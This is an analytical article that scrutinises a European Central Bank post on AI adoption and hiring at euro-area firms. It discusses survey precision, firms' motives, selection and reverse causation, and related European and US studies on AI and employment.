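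The result also depends on the controls used. Intensive users expected headcount to grow by 2.8% on average and non-users by 0.6%, a raw gap of 2.2 percentage points. In the bulletin article, Ferrando and colleagues controlled for size, sector and country, which reduced the gap to 1.3 points. The additional controls in the longer paper reduced it to 1.1, half the raw gap. Lebastard and Sondermann used still more controls but didn't publish the raw gap behind their 4%, so readers can't tell how much the controls changed the estimate.

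The "nearly 2%" result for AI investment is based on a larger group, some 1,300 firms if a quarter of about 5,300 invest in AI. The margin for a raw gap would be about 2.6 points, so this estimate is also close to the limit of what the sample can detect. It isn't clear which calendar quarter it describes either. The investment answers come from the June round, but the post doesn't specify whether the headcount changes do too. If they do, the 2% is about hiring in the spring of 2025. If they come from December, the economists could only use firms that took part in both rounds, and the sample must have been smaller.

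The estimates for intensive use, AI investment and expected headcount growth all point towards more hiring. This makes it less likely that the 4% is pure chance, but three separate surveys would be stronger evidence, because these samples overlap and two of the estimates are based on the same intensive users. The direction of the difference is better supported than its size. Intensive users were probably somewhat more likely to be growing, but the survey is not precise enough to put the difference at exactly 4%.

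### What the null result can rule out

Lebastard and Sondermann found no significant difference between AI users as a whole and non-users. These groups are much larger, with 3,268 users and about 1,700 non-users. If around 20% of both are growing, the margin of error for the raw gap is 2.3 percentage points, and the ordered probit might reduce it to about 2.

That is precise enough to rule out a large difference. If AI use had been associated with a drop in the share of growing firms from 20% to 15%, the survey would almost certainly have detected it. It would also have detected mass replacement of workers across the 70% of firms that use AI, if that had reduced their headcount during those weeks.

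The survey could easily have missed a small effect of AI in either direction. For example, AI could have stopped one in every fifty AI-using firms from growing, so that 18% of them grew instead of 20%, or it could have produced a gain of the same size. In an economy with millions of firms, either would involve a lot of jobs.

Intensive users make up 11% of the AI users in the sample. If they are 4 percentage points more likely to grow than non-users, they raise the average for all AI users by about 0.4 points, which is far too little to detect. That increase would disappear if the lighter users were half a point less likely to grow than non-users.

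Finally, a single score can be near zero even if AI changes headcount at many firms, because increases at some can offset decreases at others. The differences Lebastard and Sondermann found between firms with different reasons for using AI suggest that at least some of this offsetting is happening.

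## Why some firms using AI hire and others cut

In the December 2025 round, interviewers asked the 3,268 firms using AI what their two main reasons were, from a list of five: reducing personnel costs, improving supporting tasks such as administration, improving the firm's core activities, widening its range of products or services, and supporting research and development (R&D) or innovation. Lebastard and Sondermann grouped the firms by their answers and found that those using AI for R&D and innovation drove the extra hiring, while those using it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more.

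The text of their post does not give the size of either difference. If 15% of the AI users, or about 490 firms, were cutting labour costs, the raw gap between them and the other users would have to be nearly 4 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. So if the result for cost-cutters was significant at that level, the difference was probably at least as large as the 4 points for intensive use.

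### How common cost-cutting is

Lebastard and Sondermann argue that firms using AI to cut labour costs are too few to outweigh the others, because only 15% of AI users cite that reason. The true share is probably higher. In the ECB's report on the December round, the shares for the five reasons (33%, 29%, 15%, 13% and 10%) add up to 100%. If most firms gave two reasons, as requested, shares of firms would add up to well over 100%, so the 15% looks like a share of all the reasons given. If every firm gave two, 30% of firms named labour costs.

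Interviewers also asked firms for two main reasons for not using AI, or not using it more, and the answers allow a rough estimate of how many AI users named labour costs as a motive. The ECB's shares again add up to about 100%, with a lack of AI skills at 25%, but Chaloupka and colleagues report that 40% of firms cited this obstacle. The ratio suggests that firms gave about 1.6 reasons each. If AI users gave as many motives, around 24% of them named labour costs. This estimate is uncertain because the 25% and 40% figures may cover slightly different groups of firms.

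Even 24% could be too low. It leaves out firms for which labour savings come third, and some executives may have chosen a gentler way to describe a plan to save labour. The two options about processes, which make up 62% of the answers, both mention "quality or efficiency". The kitchen firm that halves the time its clerks spend on quotes could truthfully say that it uses AI to make administration more efficient, and then leave a clerk's post unfilled.

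A firm that wants lower labour costs may still be growing. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms backed by venture capital named personnel costs unusually often (21%) and rarely mentioned R&D or new products. They suggest these firms use AI to scale up. A start-up can keep hiring while using AI to reduce the number of people it needs.

### How the groups average out

An average can be positive or close to zero even if a small group of firms cut staff. Suppose 100 firms each use AI for one reason, and 20% of them would have added staff without it. The group sizes below are based on the ECB's shares, but the chances of adding staff are invented.

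| Reason for using AI | Firms | Chance of adding staff | Firms adding staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce labour costs | 15 | 14% | 2.1 |
| R&D, innovation or new products | 23 | 28% | 6.4 |
| Improve processes | 62 | 20% | 12.4 |
| All AI users | 100 | 20.9% | 20.9 |

AI makes 15 of the firms much less likely to grow, but the average effect is a gain of 0.9 percentage points, which is too small for the survey to detect. That would fit Lebastard and Sondermann's null result for AI users as a whole.

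Ferrando and colleagues credit the growth to firms using AI for R&D and innovation, but this reason received 13% of the answers, slightly less than labour costs. If only the 13 R&D firms in the example had the higher chance of growing, the average gain would shrink to 0.1 points. For the total to be clearly positive, either the R&D firms must respond more strongly or other firms must grow as well, plausibly those using AI to offer new products. Among firms no more than five years old, which are the most likely to use AI intensively, new products made up 22% of the reasons and R&D only 11%.

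Counting firms instead of answers would enlarge both groups, so it would not necessarily change the balance between them. But it would show more firms with a motive associated with cutting jobs, and it would place the firms that named both labour costs and R&D in both groups.

If motives matter this much, AI use should be linked to less hiring in sectors where cost-cutting is a common motive. Cutting personnel costs accounts for 21% of firms' reasons for using AI in trade, 18% in construction, and 18% in accommodation and transport, but only 9% in information technology, communications and R&D services. In *Institutional Context and the Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence in European SMEs*, Santos and Molica (2026) found that among small and medium-sized firms in the same survey round, AI use was linked to a higher chance of growth mainly in services, and to a higher risk of a shrinking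 workforce only in construction. This fits the prediction for construction but not for trade, which has more cost-cutting and less R&D than construction.

Motive may also explain part of the 4% for intensive use. Chaloupka and colleagues write that intensive users more often cite R&D and new products as reasons for using AI, while firms at an early stage tend to cite costs and efficiency. Intensive users may therefore hire more partly because of what they want from AI, and a firm that used it just as heavily to save on wages might not hire at all. But the ECB's report on the same survey round describes the reasons as similar at every level of use, so the difference in motives may be small.

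### Small and large firms

Lebastard and Sondermann also report that small firms drive "the effect" and that AI is neutral for employment at large firms. This statement comes right after their result on AI investment, so "the effect" may refer to investment alone or to intensive use as well. They don't define a small firm.

The finding for large firms is weak because only about 30 large firms in the sample use AI intensively. If 24% of these and 20% of the other large firms were growing, the margin of error for the difference would be about 16 percentage points. For investment, it would be roughly 8 points if half of the large firms invested. Either way, the survey would probably not detect a gain in large firms equal to the 4-point gain in small ones, so "no detectable effect" would be a safer description than "neutral".

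The two economists cite in support "a similar study by the European Investment Bank" (EIB), the EU's lending institution, but don't give its title. The most likely candidate is an EIB working paper by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. They conclude that, in the short run, AI raises workers' output and doesn't replace them. Their abstract reports that the productivity gains are concentrated in medium and large firms. Small firms could still be hiring more, since a firm whose staff grows as fast as its sales doesn't increase its output per worker, but the paper's finding doesn't confirm that small firms drive the hiring.

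Santos and Molica found a link between AI use and growth among firms with 10 to 249 employees, but no significant link among firms with fewer than ten. If Lebastard and Sondermann's "small firms" include those with fewer than ten employees, these may contribute little to the result. Santos and Molica left out large firms, so they can't confirm what Lebastard and Sondermann found for that group. They also found that AI use in general was associated with a higher chance of growth, while Lebastard and Sondermann found no significant difference. Both teams used the same survey round, so their different answers on this main comparison suggest that the result depends on the choice of firms and method.

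Firms with fewer than 250 employees make up 92% of the sample, so they can easily determine the average result. If these firms gained 4.3 points and large firms gained nothing, the average gain would be 4 points with every firm counted equally. It would fall to about 3 points with firms weighted by employment, because large firms carry roughly a third of that weight. Lebastard and Sondermann don't specify whether they weighted their model.

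Total employment can fall even when more firms grow than shrink. If AI leads four firms with ten employees each to hire one person apiece, and one firm with 1,000 employees to cut ten jobs, four firms grow and one shrinks, but total employment falls by six.

Differences in motive probably explain little of the split in hiring by firm size. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms with fewer than ten employees mentioned new products (14% against 9%) and R&D (16% against 12%) more often than large firms, while medium-sized and large firms put more emphasis on personnel costs. Under the invented probabilities in the table, the extra R&D and new products would raise hiring at the smallest firms by only 0.7 points. An earlier bulletin article by Ferrando and colleagues described the differences in motive between size classes as not significant.

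A simpler explanation is that a single hire is more likely to change a small firm's answer. If a company with eight employees takes on a programmer, its answer changes from "unchanged" to "increased". In a company of 5,000, dozens of people join and leave in the same quarter, so one extra programmer rarely affects whether the total rises or falls.

### Hiring people to build and run AI

Lebastard and Sondermann's first explanation for the extra hiring is that firms need people to put AI into operation and support it while existing production processes keep running. They think many of the new employees are highly skilled, but they are guessing from firms' use of AI for R&D, because the survey has no question on the kind of workers hired.

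A later round of the survey offers a partial test. Between 21 May and 26 June 2026, the ECB asked 5,087 firms what kinds of AI investment they planned for the next 12 months, and let them choose more than one:

- 49% planned to spend on AI tools, such as software licences.
- 46% planned to train their current employees.
- 40% planned to spend on data and infrastructure.
- 12% planned to hire AI specialists.
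- 38% chose none of these.

The ECB's text describes these figures as percentages of firms planning to invest in AI, but the notes to its chart give all firms as the base. The notes are probably right, because 38% of firms selected none of the options, which would be unlikely if they all planned to invest. If so, 62% of firms planned some AI investment. About three-quarters of those planned training, and about one in five planned to hire specialists.

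Most firms therefore expect to run AI largely with their existing staff. Many don't need anyone to build AI systems. *AI adoption and workforce change in SMEs* (Etheridge, Bharier and Morais, 2026) found that most small and medium-sized UK firms using AI relied on generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and that only around one firm in ten had a system made for its own needs. A firm with a few chatbot subscriptions has little reason to hire anyone to manage them, which may be why firms that use AI lightly don't stand out in the hiring figures.

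But 12% could be enough to explain the result. If the planned hires were spread evenly over the year, 3% of all firms would recruit a specialist in any three-month period. Lebastard and Sondermann found extra hiring of nearly 2 percentage points among investors, which make up a fourth of firms, so that is about 0.5% of all firms. Even if most of the specialists replaced people who left, the remaining hires could account for the extra hiring.

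The comparison could err in either direction. The June answers are plans from half a year after the hiring in question, and firms may not carry them out. Some may be unable to find the specialists they want. In December, 59% of firms called the availability of skilled labour or experienced managers a major concern. The category also leaves out ordinary employees who keep the old process going during the change, such as an extra clerk at the kitchen firm. So the June figures make the first explanation plausible for a minority of firms, but they can't show whether AI specialists were among the people hired in late 2025.

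The pattern by firm size is harder to explain. Large firms were more likely than smaller ones to plan every type of AI investment, including investment in specialists, yet Lebastard and Sondermann found the extra hiring at small firms. A single hire stands out less in a large company, which could explain the difference.

### Hiring because the business is growing

The second explanation is the scale effect, which usually starts with a gain in productivity. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a gain in their July 2026 paper. The survey doesn't record output per worker, so they inferred whether it rose or fell from firms' answers about turnover and headcount.

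| | Headcount fell | Headcount unchanged | Headcount rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turnover rose** | Productive | Productive | Left out |
| **Turnover unchanged** | Productive | Left out | Not productive |
| **Turnover fell** | Left out | Not productive | Not productive |

Ferrando and colleagues left out the three combinations in which firms gave the same answer about turnover and employment, because turnover per employee could then have moved in either direction. Among the remaining firms, AI users were no more likely than non-users to be classed as productive. In information technology, communications and R&D services, however, AI users were more likely to report a productivity gain over the previous three months, and the results were similar for light and intensive users. When the researchers used firms' expectations for the next three months instead, only intensive users in these sectors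 had a statistically significant lead over non-users.

The null result for the average firm is weak evidence about whether AI helps firms to scale up, because the analysis leaves out firms that both sell more and hire more (the top right cell). If the kitchen firm cut its prices, won many new customers and took on a second designer, it would be excluded. The analysis is even less suited to testing the first explanation, because a firm that hired someone to set up the tool while sales stayed the same would count as "not productive", while one that replaced a clerk with AI and kept its sales would count as productive.

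The gains in technology and research are similarly ambiguous. They come from firms that sold more without adding staff or cut staff without losing sales. Higher sales per employee may let a firm expand later, but the study's definition of a productive firm excludes any that were hiring at the time. The comparison group is also small, since nearly all firms in these sectors use AI.

Some evidence supports the indicator as a general measure of productivity. The share of firms rated as productive fell to 21% in 2020, during the pandemic, and peaked at 43% in the recovery of 2022, in line with labour productivity in the euro area. Ferrando and colleagues also matched firms with their balance sheets for 2014 to 2022 and found higher value added per employee at the firms rated as productive. This is limited evidence because it compares levels of productivity, while the indicator is meant to capture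 changes. Turnover is also measured in money, so a firm that only raised its prices could appear to have become more productive.

In the same paper, a net 13% of intensive users reported higher sales in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2% of non-users. A net 25% of intensive users reported higher headcount, compared with 0% of non-users. The intensive users' lead was more than twice as large in headcount as in sales. Some of them may have been hiring for business they expected to win, as they were also more optimistic about sales. But if AI had already enlarged these firms, their lead in sales should have been larger.

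After controlling for size, sector and location, Ferrando and colleagues found that intensive users were 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to report a larger workforce. Lebastard and Sondermann's 4-point difference covers the same quarter, but their model also controls for turnover and other business conditions. These controls remove much of any scale effect, because if AI raised a firm's sales and the firm hired to serve the new customers, the model would attribute the hiring to the sales. The 4-point figure mostly reflects a difference between firms whose business was developing similarly, so it fits the first explanation better than the second.

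But the extra controls can hardly account for the whole drop from 21 points to 4. Even if one in four firms with rising turnover hired because of it, an 11-point lead in turnover would explain less than 3 points of extra hiring. Weighting may explain more. If Ferrando and colleagues weighted this estimate by employment, as they did their published shares, the 30 or so large intensive users would strongly influence it. If those firms were growing, they could have pushed the estimate far above an unweighted one. Large firms using AI intensively would then have been adding staff, contrary to the finding that AI is neutral for them.

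## Whether AI causes the extra hiring

Suppose the 4-point difference is real, and intensive users of AI did grow more often than comparable firms in late 2025. The claim that AI caused the extra hiring needs three more premises:

1. Apart from AI, the firms in the comparison were alike in everything that affects hiring.
2. The firms were using AI before they hired.
3. The controls in the model remove other causes of hiring, but none of AI's own effect.

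### Whether the firms were alike

An owner who wants to double a business in three years is likely to recruit people and try new technology. The firm might have recruited just as many people without AI. Firms that adopt AI may have differed from other firms before they adopted it, a problem economists call selection.

Selection doesn't have to be strong to produce a gap of 4 points. Say that firms with ambitious owners are 20 points more likely to add staff in a quarter than other firms with similar sales and profits. If half of the intensive users have such owners, compared with 30% of the non-users, the gap in hiring is

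(50% − 30%) × 20 points = 4 points

even if AI has no effect at all.

Lebastard and Sondermann control for changes in turnover, profitability, investment and the firm's outlook. Ambitious and well-run firms tend to have rising sales and a good outlook, so the model mostly compares them with other firms that are doing well. This probably removes much of the selection bias. But these controls record only the direction of each change, so a start-up that doubled its sales gets the same value as a bakery that sold 2% more, even though the start-up is more likely to be hiring.

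The controls also leave out some likely causes of both AI use and hiring, such as access to finance. Chaloupka and colleagues found that intensive AI users were more likely than similar lighter users to combine several sources of finance. A firm that can raise money for AI can also raise it for wages. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that a firm's ability to adopt AI seems to depend heavily on the strength of its balance sheet. The control for profitability measures whether profits rose that quarter, but not how much cash the firm already had.

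Lebastard and Sondermann found no significant difference in hiring between firms that use AI and firms that don't. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that AI users are just better firms, since better firms should hire more even if AI did nothing for them. If selection explains the extra hiring, it would have to do so mainly by separating intensive users from light ones. That is plausible, because rebuilding a firm's work around AI takes far more money and ambition than trying out a chatbot.

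The results on motives have the same weakness. A firm that already needs to shrink has a reason to use AI to cut labour costs, while one about to launch a product has a reason to use it for R&D. The difference in hiring between them could come from plans they made before they considered AI.

Some firms take part in the survey repeatedly, so economists could check how often the intensive AI users of 2025 were adding staff in, say, 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If they were already 4 points ahead of similar firms, AI would be unlikely to explain most of the gap. The check would be imprecise, because there are only 354 intensive users and few of them will have taken part that long ago.

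### Whether AI came first

In December, executives described their use of AI and the change in their headcount in the same interview. Their answers don't show which came first.

Suppose the kitchen firm wins a contract in October to fit out a block of flats. It hires a second designer, and in November it buys an AI tool because the clerks can't keep up with the paperwork. In December the owner reports a larger workforce and significant use of AI. In this case growth led the firm to adopt AI, which is reverse causation. New employees can also bring AI with them, for instance if the designer got used to it in a previous job.

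However, few firms go from no AI to "significant use" within a few weeks. Most intensive users had probably been using AI before the quarter began, and so before the hiring that the survey measured. This is a good answer to the kitchen example but not to a slower version of it. Growth often lasts for years, so a firm that has been expanding since 2023 may have bought AI in 2024 to cope with the extra work, and still be hiring at the end of 2025 for the same reasons as before it bought AI.

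The order of events may be clearer for AI investment. Firms reported their investments in June, so if the headcounts in that comparison come from the December round, the investment came first. But firms also invest because they expect to grow. A retailer that has leased three new shops may buy a forecasting system in the spring and hire the sales staff in the autumn.

The finding that firms planning to invest in AI expect a larger workforce is even weaker evidence that AI causes hiring. At each firm, one executive answered both questions on the same day, and an optimist will tend to give high answers to both. Lebastard and Sondermann control for the firm's general investment plans, which should remove some of the effect of this optimism but probably not all.

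### Whether the controls remove too much

Controlling for turnover and profits reduces selection bias, but it causes a new problem if AI itself changes them. In an example with invented numbers, a lottery decides which firms get AI, which rules out selection and reverse causation.

| | Firms with AI | Firms without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share with rising turnover | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of adding staff if turnover rises | 42% | 40% |
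| Chance of adding staff if it doesn't | 12% | 10% |
| Share of all firms adding staff | 27% | 19% |

AI raises the share of firms adding staff by 8 points. Two of these points are a direct effect, such as hiring someone to run the technology. The other six arise because AI increases sales, and firms with rising sales hire. An economist who holds turnover fixed compares 42% with 40%, and 12% with 10%, and reports an effect of 2 points, which leaves out the three-quarters of AI's effect that comes through sales.

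The error can also go the other way. Suppose an AI system costs more than it earns in its first year, so profits fall and the firm freezes recruitment. A model that holds profitability fixed will leave out these lost hires. Because the model also holds physical investment fixed, it will leave out the hires lost when a firm spends its money on AI instead of a new workshop. In both cases the estimate makes AI look better for hiring than it is.

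Holding turnover fixed can even create a difference in hiring where AI has no effect on it. Suppose AI raises turnover at every firm that has it but doesn't affect hiring. Half of all firms, with or without AI, are also near a new housing estate, which raises their turnover and increases their chance of adding staff from 10% to 30%. Among firms with rising turnover, all those without AI are near an estate, so 30% of them add staff. Only half of those with AI are near one, so 20% add staff. AI therefore appears to reduce the share of firms adding staff by 10 percentage points.

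The apparent effect of AI reverses if the other cause of rising turnover is a price increase that drives customers away. Suppose firms that raised their prices have a 10% chance of adding staff and other firms have a 30% chance. Among firms with rising turnover, 10% of those without AI and 20% of those with AI then add staff, so AI appears to raise the chance of adding staff by 10 percentage points.

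Leaving out the controls for turnover and profits is not obviously better, because much of the 21-point lead that Ferrando and colleagues found without them may come from growth unrelated to AI. Selection may inflate both the 4-point and 21-point figures, and the controls can distort the lower one in either direction, so the two figures are not lower and upper limits on AI's effect.

A better model would control for each firm's turnover and profits before it started using AI. AI can't have changed those, so controlling for them would reduce selection bias without removing any of AI's effect. This would require knowing when each firm started using AI, which the survey's question about AI use doesn't cover.

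### Firms that had closed

The survey covers only firms that still exist. If some firms went bankrupt after investing heavily in AI, the remaining intensive users are the ones that succeeded with it, and the survey overstates the extra hiring. If AI users instead took customers from firms without AI and drove some of them out of business, the remaining non-users are unusually strong, and the survey understates the extra hiring.

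Leaving out firms that closed causes only a small error within one quarter. If an extra 2% of intensive users had closed that autumn, the share of the original group adding staff would be 23.5% instead of 24%. Closures could matter much more over several years, especially in a count of jobs, because a firm that closes loses all its jobs.

### A comparison based on American firms

One way around selection and reverse causation is to find something that pushes some firms towards AI but has no other connection with their hiring. The closest European study with a causal design, by Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the EIB, used the behaviour of US firms for this purpose.

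Their data come from the EIB's annual investment survey, which covers about 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and 800 in the United States, and from the firms' accounts. Aldasoro and colleagues identify adopters by their use of "big data analytics and AI technologies". By this measure 45% of large firms had adopted AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49 employees. The method has three steps:

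1. For each EU firm, they look for US firms of the same sector and size, with similar levels of innovation, investment and external finance and similar management practices.
2. They calculate the share of those US firms that use AI and assign it to the EU firm.
3. They use the assigned share, instead of the EU firm's own decision, to estimate the effect of AI.

The assigned share is an instrumental variable. In the simplest case, the calculation is

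effect of AI = difference in the outcome ÷ difference in AI use

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of firms using AI is 10 percentage points higher among EU firms with high assigned shares than among those with low shares, and that their productivity is 0.4% higher on average. If AI is the only reason for the higher productivity, all of the difference comes from the additional 10% of firms that use AI, so adopting AI raises a firm's productivity by 0.4% ÷ 0.10 = 4%.

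This deals well with reverse causation, since a growing furniture maker in Portugal has no influence on whether its counterparts in Ohio use AI.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI adoption raises labour productivity by 4%, a figure unrelated to the 4% in the ECB post. They attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment, software or other capital per employee. Adopters paid higher wages, and their employment did not change in the short run. With the same number of workers each producing 4% more, output must also have risen by about 4%. Demand was therefore high enough to keep existing staff busy, but not high enough to require more workers.

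This strengthens the ECB post's case that AI was not replacing workers at the average adopter. It does not support the idea that AI makes firms hire more, although an average over all adopters could hide such an effect among firms that use AI intensively.

The weak point is the assumption that the rate of AI use among US firms is connected with European firms' results only through AI. In a column quoted by a reader on Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the researchers argue that US firms operate under different institutions, regulations and policies, so their AI use reflects technology rather than conditions particular to the EU. That rules out, for example, a French subsidy that encourages firms both to buy AI and to hire, but not causes that affect both the US and Europe. If demand for cloud software grows worldwide, American software companies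 may adopt more AI while European ones hire more programmers.

The matching may also reintroduce selection bias. If innovative, well-managed American firms use a lot of AI, EU firms that resemble them get high assigned shares. But such firms may be more productive anyway. The researchers report that the matched firms are nearly identical on observable characteristics, which shows that the American firms are good counterparts, but not that EU firms with high assigned shares are similar to those with low ones. To make these two groups of EU firms comparable, the model also has to hold innovation and management fixed.

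Small violations matter because the method divides by the difference in AI use. In the invented example, if good management alone accounted for 0.2% of the extra productivity, the estimated effect of AI would be twice the true effect.

One Slashdot reader also objected that American adoption rates needn't predict European ones. Researchers can check this directly in the data, unlike the assumption about other connections. The number of American firms is a more serious limitation. If the 800 firms were spread evenly over four sectors and four size classes, each group would have only 50, before any matching on management or finance. The measure of adoption also includes big data analytics, so a firm could count as an adopter without using anything like a chatbot.

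### French firms before and after adoption

The other approach is to follow the same firms over time. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, did this for France with employment records from 2014 to 2022. Among firms that had not adopted AI by 2017, they compared 232 that adopted it between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that did not.

French adopters had 108 employees on average, against 35 at other firms, and three times the share of engineers. A method called difference-in-differences accounts for such gaps by comparing how much each group changed over time. If adopters grew by 15% and non-adopters by 10%, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points, regardless of how large each group was at the start. The method removes every lasting difference between firms, including unmeasured ones such as a good location. It assumes that the two groups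 would have grown at the same rate without AI.

Aghion and colleagues found that employment and sales at firms that adopted AI both rose by about 5% relative to non-adopters. For a firm with 108 employees, that is about five extra jobs. Sales per employee barely changed, so this looks more like firms expanding than AI replacing workers.

The effect also varied with what firms used AI for. Employment grew where they used it for purposes such as IT security, and fell where they used it for administrative processes. This resembles the split between growth-minded and cost-cutting firms in the ECB post. The evidence is better than the post's, because a lasting difference between the two kinds of firm can't explain the result.

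There are still several ways in which AI might not be the cause:

- The surveys of AI use date from 2017 and 2020, so the year of adoption is uncertain. A firm that expanded in 2018 and bought AI in 2020 would count as having grown after adoption, and reverse causation is therefore still possible within those three years.
- Something else may have helped the adopters at the same time, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. The pandemic is an obvious candidate. They compare firms within broad industries, and if one of these includes both ordinary shops and online retailers, the online retailers' boom in 2020 could look like an effect of AI.
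- They include only firms with data for every year from 2014 to 2022, so any that adopted AI and then failed are missing.

They defend the method by pointing to their earlier research on automation in manufacturing, where a difference-in-differences comparison and an instrumental variable gave similar results. That is reassuring about the method in general, but the earlier research covered a different technology, which different firms adopted. The French study also did not measure the adoption of generative AI. It makes it more believable that AI affects hiring, but it does not show that chatbots did so in 2025.

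A newer American study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), covers generative AI. It linked AI spending on company cards and bills to workforce records for 21,559 firms. The payments are dated, so the timing of adoption is much clearer than in either SAFE or the French data. After adoption, employment rose by roughly 10% at the firms that invested most in AI and did not change significantly at those that invested little, much as in the ECB post.

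That pattern could also arise because growth leads firms to spend more on AI. A growing firm needs more software licences, so the "heavy" group will include many firms that are there because they grew, unless researchers classify firms by spending per employee or by initial spending. Owners also know more about next year's orders than researchers can see in the data, and may buy AI just before an expansion they have already decided on.

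### The experiment inside the December survey

The December 2025 round of SAFE included a randomised trial, which Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Innovation without Borders?* They designed it to test whether firms invest more in AI when they learn that their competitors are doing so, but it could also be used to study hiring.

The 3,300 firms in the trial first estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. A randomly chosen half then received the true shares from the June round. For industrial firms with fewer than 50 employees, the domestic share was 31% in Germany and 13% in France, according to Ferrando and colleagues. Finally, all the firms estimated how many of their competitors would invest in AI in future and stated how much of their own investment would go to AI.

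Executives who received the information expected a larger share of their domestic competitors to be investing in AI than the other executives did, by 4.3 percentage points. They also planned to put nearly 2 percentage points more of their firms' investment into AI, an increase of about a fifth over the average firm's planned 9%. Baumann and colleagues estimate that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

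A randomly chosen half of the firms received the information, so on average the two halves have equally ambitious owners, equal access to finance and the same history of growth. If economists tracked headcounts through 2026 and 2027 and found that the informed half grew more, selection and reverse causation could not explain the difference. Economists would also not need to control for turnover, so the estimate would include any hiring that came from higher sales.

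The main obstacle is that the information changed so little. Make the generous assumption that it turned an extra 5% of firms into intensive users, and that intensive use really does raise the chance of adding staff by 4 points. The informed half would then be ahead by

5% × 4 points = 0.2 points

If about 20% of firms add staff in a quarter, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 1,650 firms is 2.7 points. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take more than 600,000 firms. Combining eight quarters would at best reduce it to about 1 point. A follow-up that found no difference would be very weak evidence on whether AI causes hiring, because it could detect only a very large effect.

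Firms may also not carry out their plans. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in an earlier experiment with the Bank of Italy, factories started installing or upgrading robots after learning they were behind their competitors. Ferrando and colleagues describe the Italian result more cautiously, as a rise in firms' plans to adopt. A follow-up study would have to measure what firms actually bought before linking any difference in headcount to AI.

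The two halves will also become harder to compare over time. Firms drop out of the survey, and those that shrink or close may drop out more often. Matching the firms to their published accounts, as Ferrando and colleagues did for an earlier period, would help with this. Firms in the uninformed half can also learn the shares of competitors investing in AI, which are now public.

Finally, the information could affect hiring directly. An executive who learns that a third of the firm's competitors have invested in AI might recruit a salesperson to defend market share, or put off hiring until the competitors' plans are clearer. The headcounts of the two halves would then differ even if neither had invested in AI.

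## What firm headcounts say about workers and total employment

Even if AI did lead intensive users to hire, their growing headcounts would not settle whether AI is replacing jobs. The statement "AI is not replacing jobs" can make a claim at three levels:

1. Firms: those that use AI don't employ fewer people because of it.
2. Groups of workers: no occupation or age group has fewer jobs because of AI.
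3. The whole economy: total employment is no lower because of AI.

Lebastard and Sondermann compared firms, so their results are direct evidence only about firms. SAFE has no questions about employees' ages or jobs, and differences between firms don't show how total employment changed.

### How firms can grow while jobs disappear

Suppose AI lets the kitchen firm cut its prices and win customers from a rival that doesn't use AI. The kitchen firm grows from ten employees to twelve, and the rival shrinks from ten to seven. The two firms together now employ one person fewer, but a survey would record that the AI user hired and the non-user cut staff.

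When a firm that uses AI takes business from a rival that doesn't, the rival's loss makes AI look better for hiring, because the study compares users with non-users. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with AI and one without, and 20% of the firms in each would normally add staff. If AI only moves business from non-users to users, perhaps 22% of users and 18% of non-users would add staff. The gap would be 4 percentage points, the same as in the ECB post, although no more firms would be growing than before.

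A firm can also grow while one kind of worker loses out. Suppose a software company of 100 people normally hires three graduates a quarter to replace the three people who leave. AI now writes the simple code, so this quarter the company hires four experienced engineers instead of the graduates. Its headcount rises to 101, but the three graduates it would have hired have to look elsewhere.

A kitchen firm with ten employees might use AI to do its accounts and end its contract with a bookkeeping company. Its headcount would stay at ten. The bookkeeping company may then cut a job, and if it doesn't use AI itself, the survey would record a job lost at a non-user.

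Some of the earliest measured losses were among freelancers, whom SAFE doesn't count as employees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on an online labour platform where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. It also cites other research that found demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

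### Exposed occupations in Europe before ChatGPT

Lebastard and Sondermann say their results agree with most of the small body of European research on AI's current and near-term effects, and they cite two papers. One is *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* by Albanesi and colleagues (2023), the research behind the 2023 ECB bulletin that found that the share of employment in occupations exposed to AI was rising.

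This is evidence about occupations, which the ECB's survey cannot provide. But the data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. At that time, AI at work mostly meant tools for prediction, image recognition and translation. A rising share also shows only that exposed occupations grew faster than others, not whether total employment rose or fell. Lebastard and Sondermann cite the other paper, *AI and employment in Europe* by Guarascio and Reljic (2025), without describing its results.

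### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence that AI may be harming one group of workers comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data on millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI (roughly, how much of the work language models could speed up) and tracked employment by age from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

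Their revision of August 2026 extends the data to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, according to their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Employment of the exposed group is therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

below where it would be if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Only about half of the 19% is an actual fall in employment. The rest arises because less exposed young workers gained jobs.

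Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job displacement. The gap for young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, much like the software company in the example. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI tends to carry out tasks for people, while employment is flat or rising where it mostly assists them.

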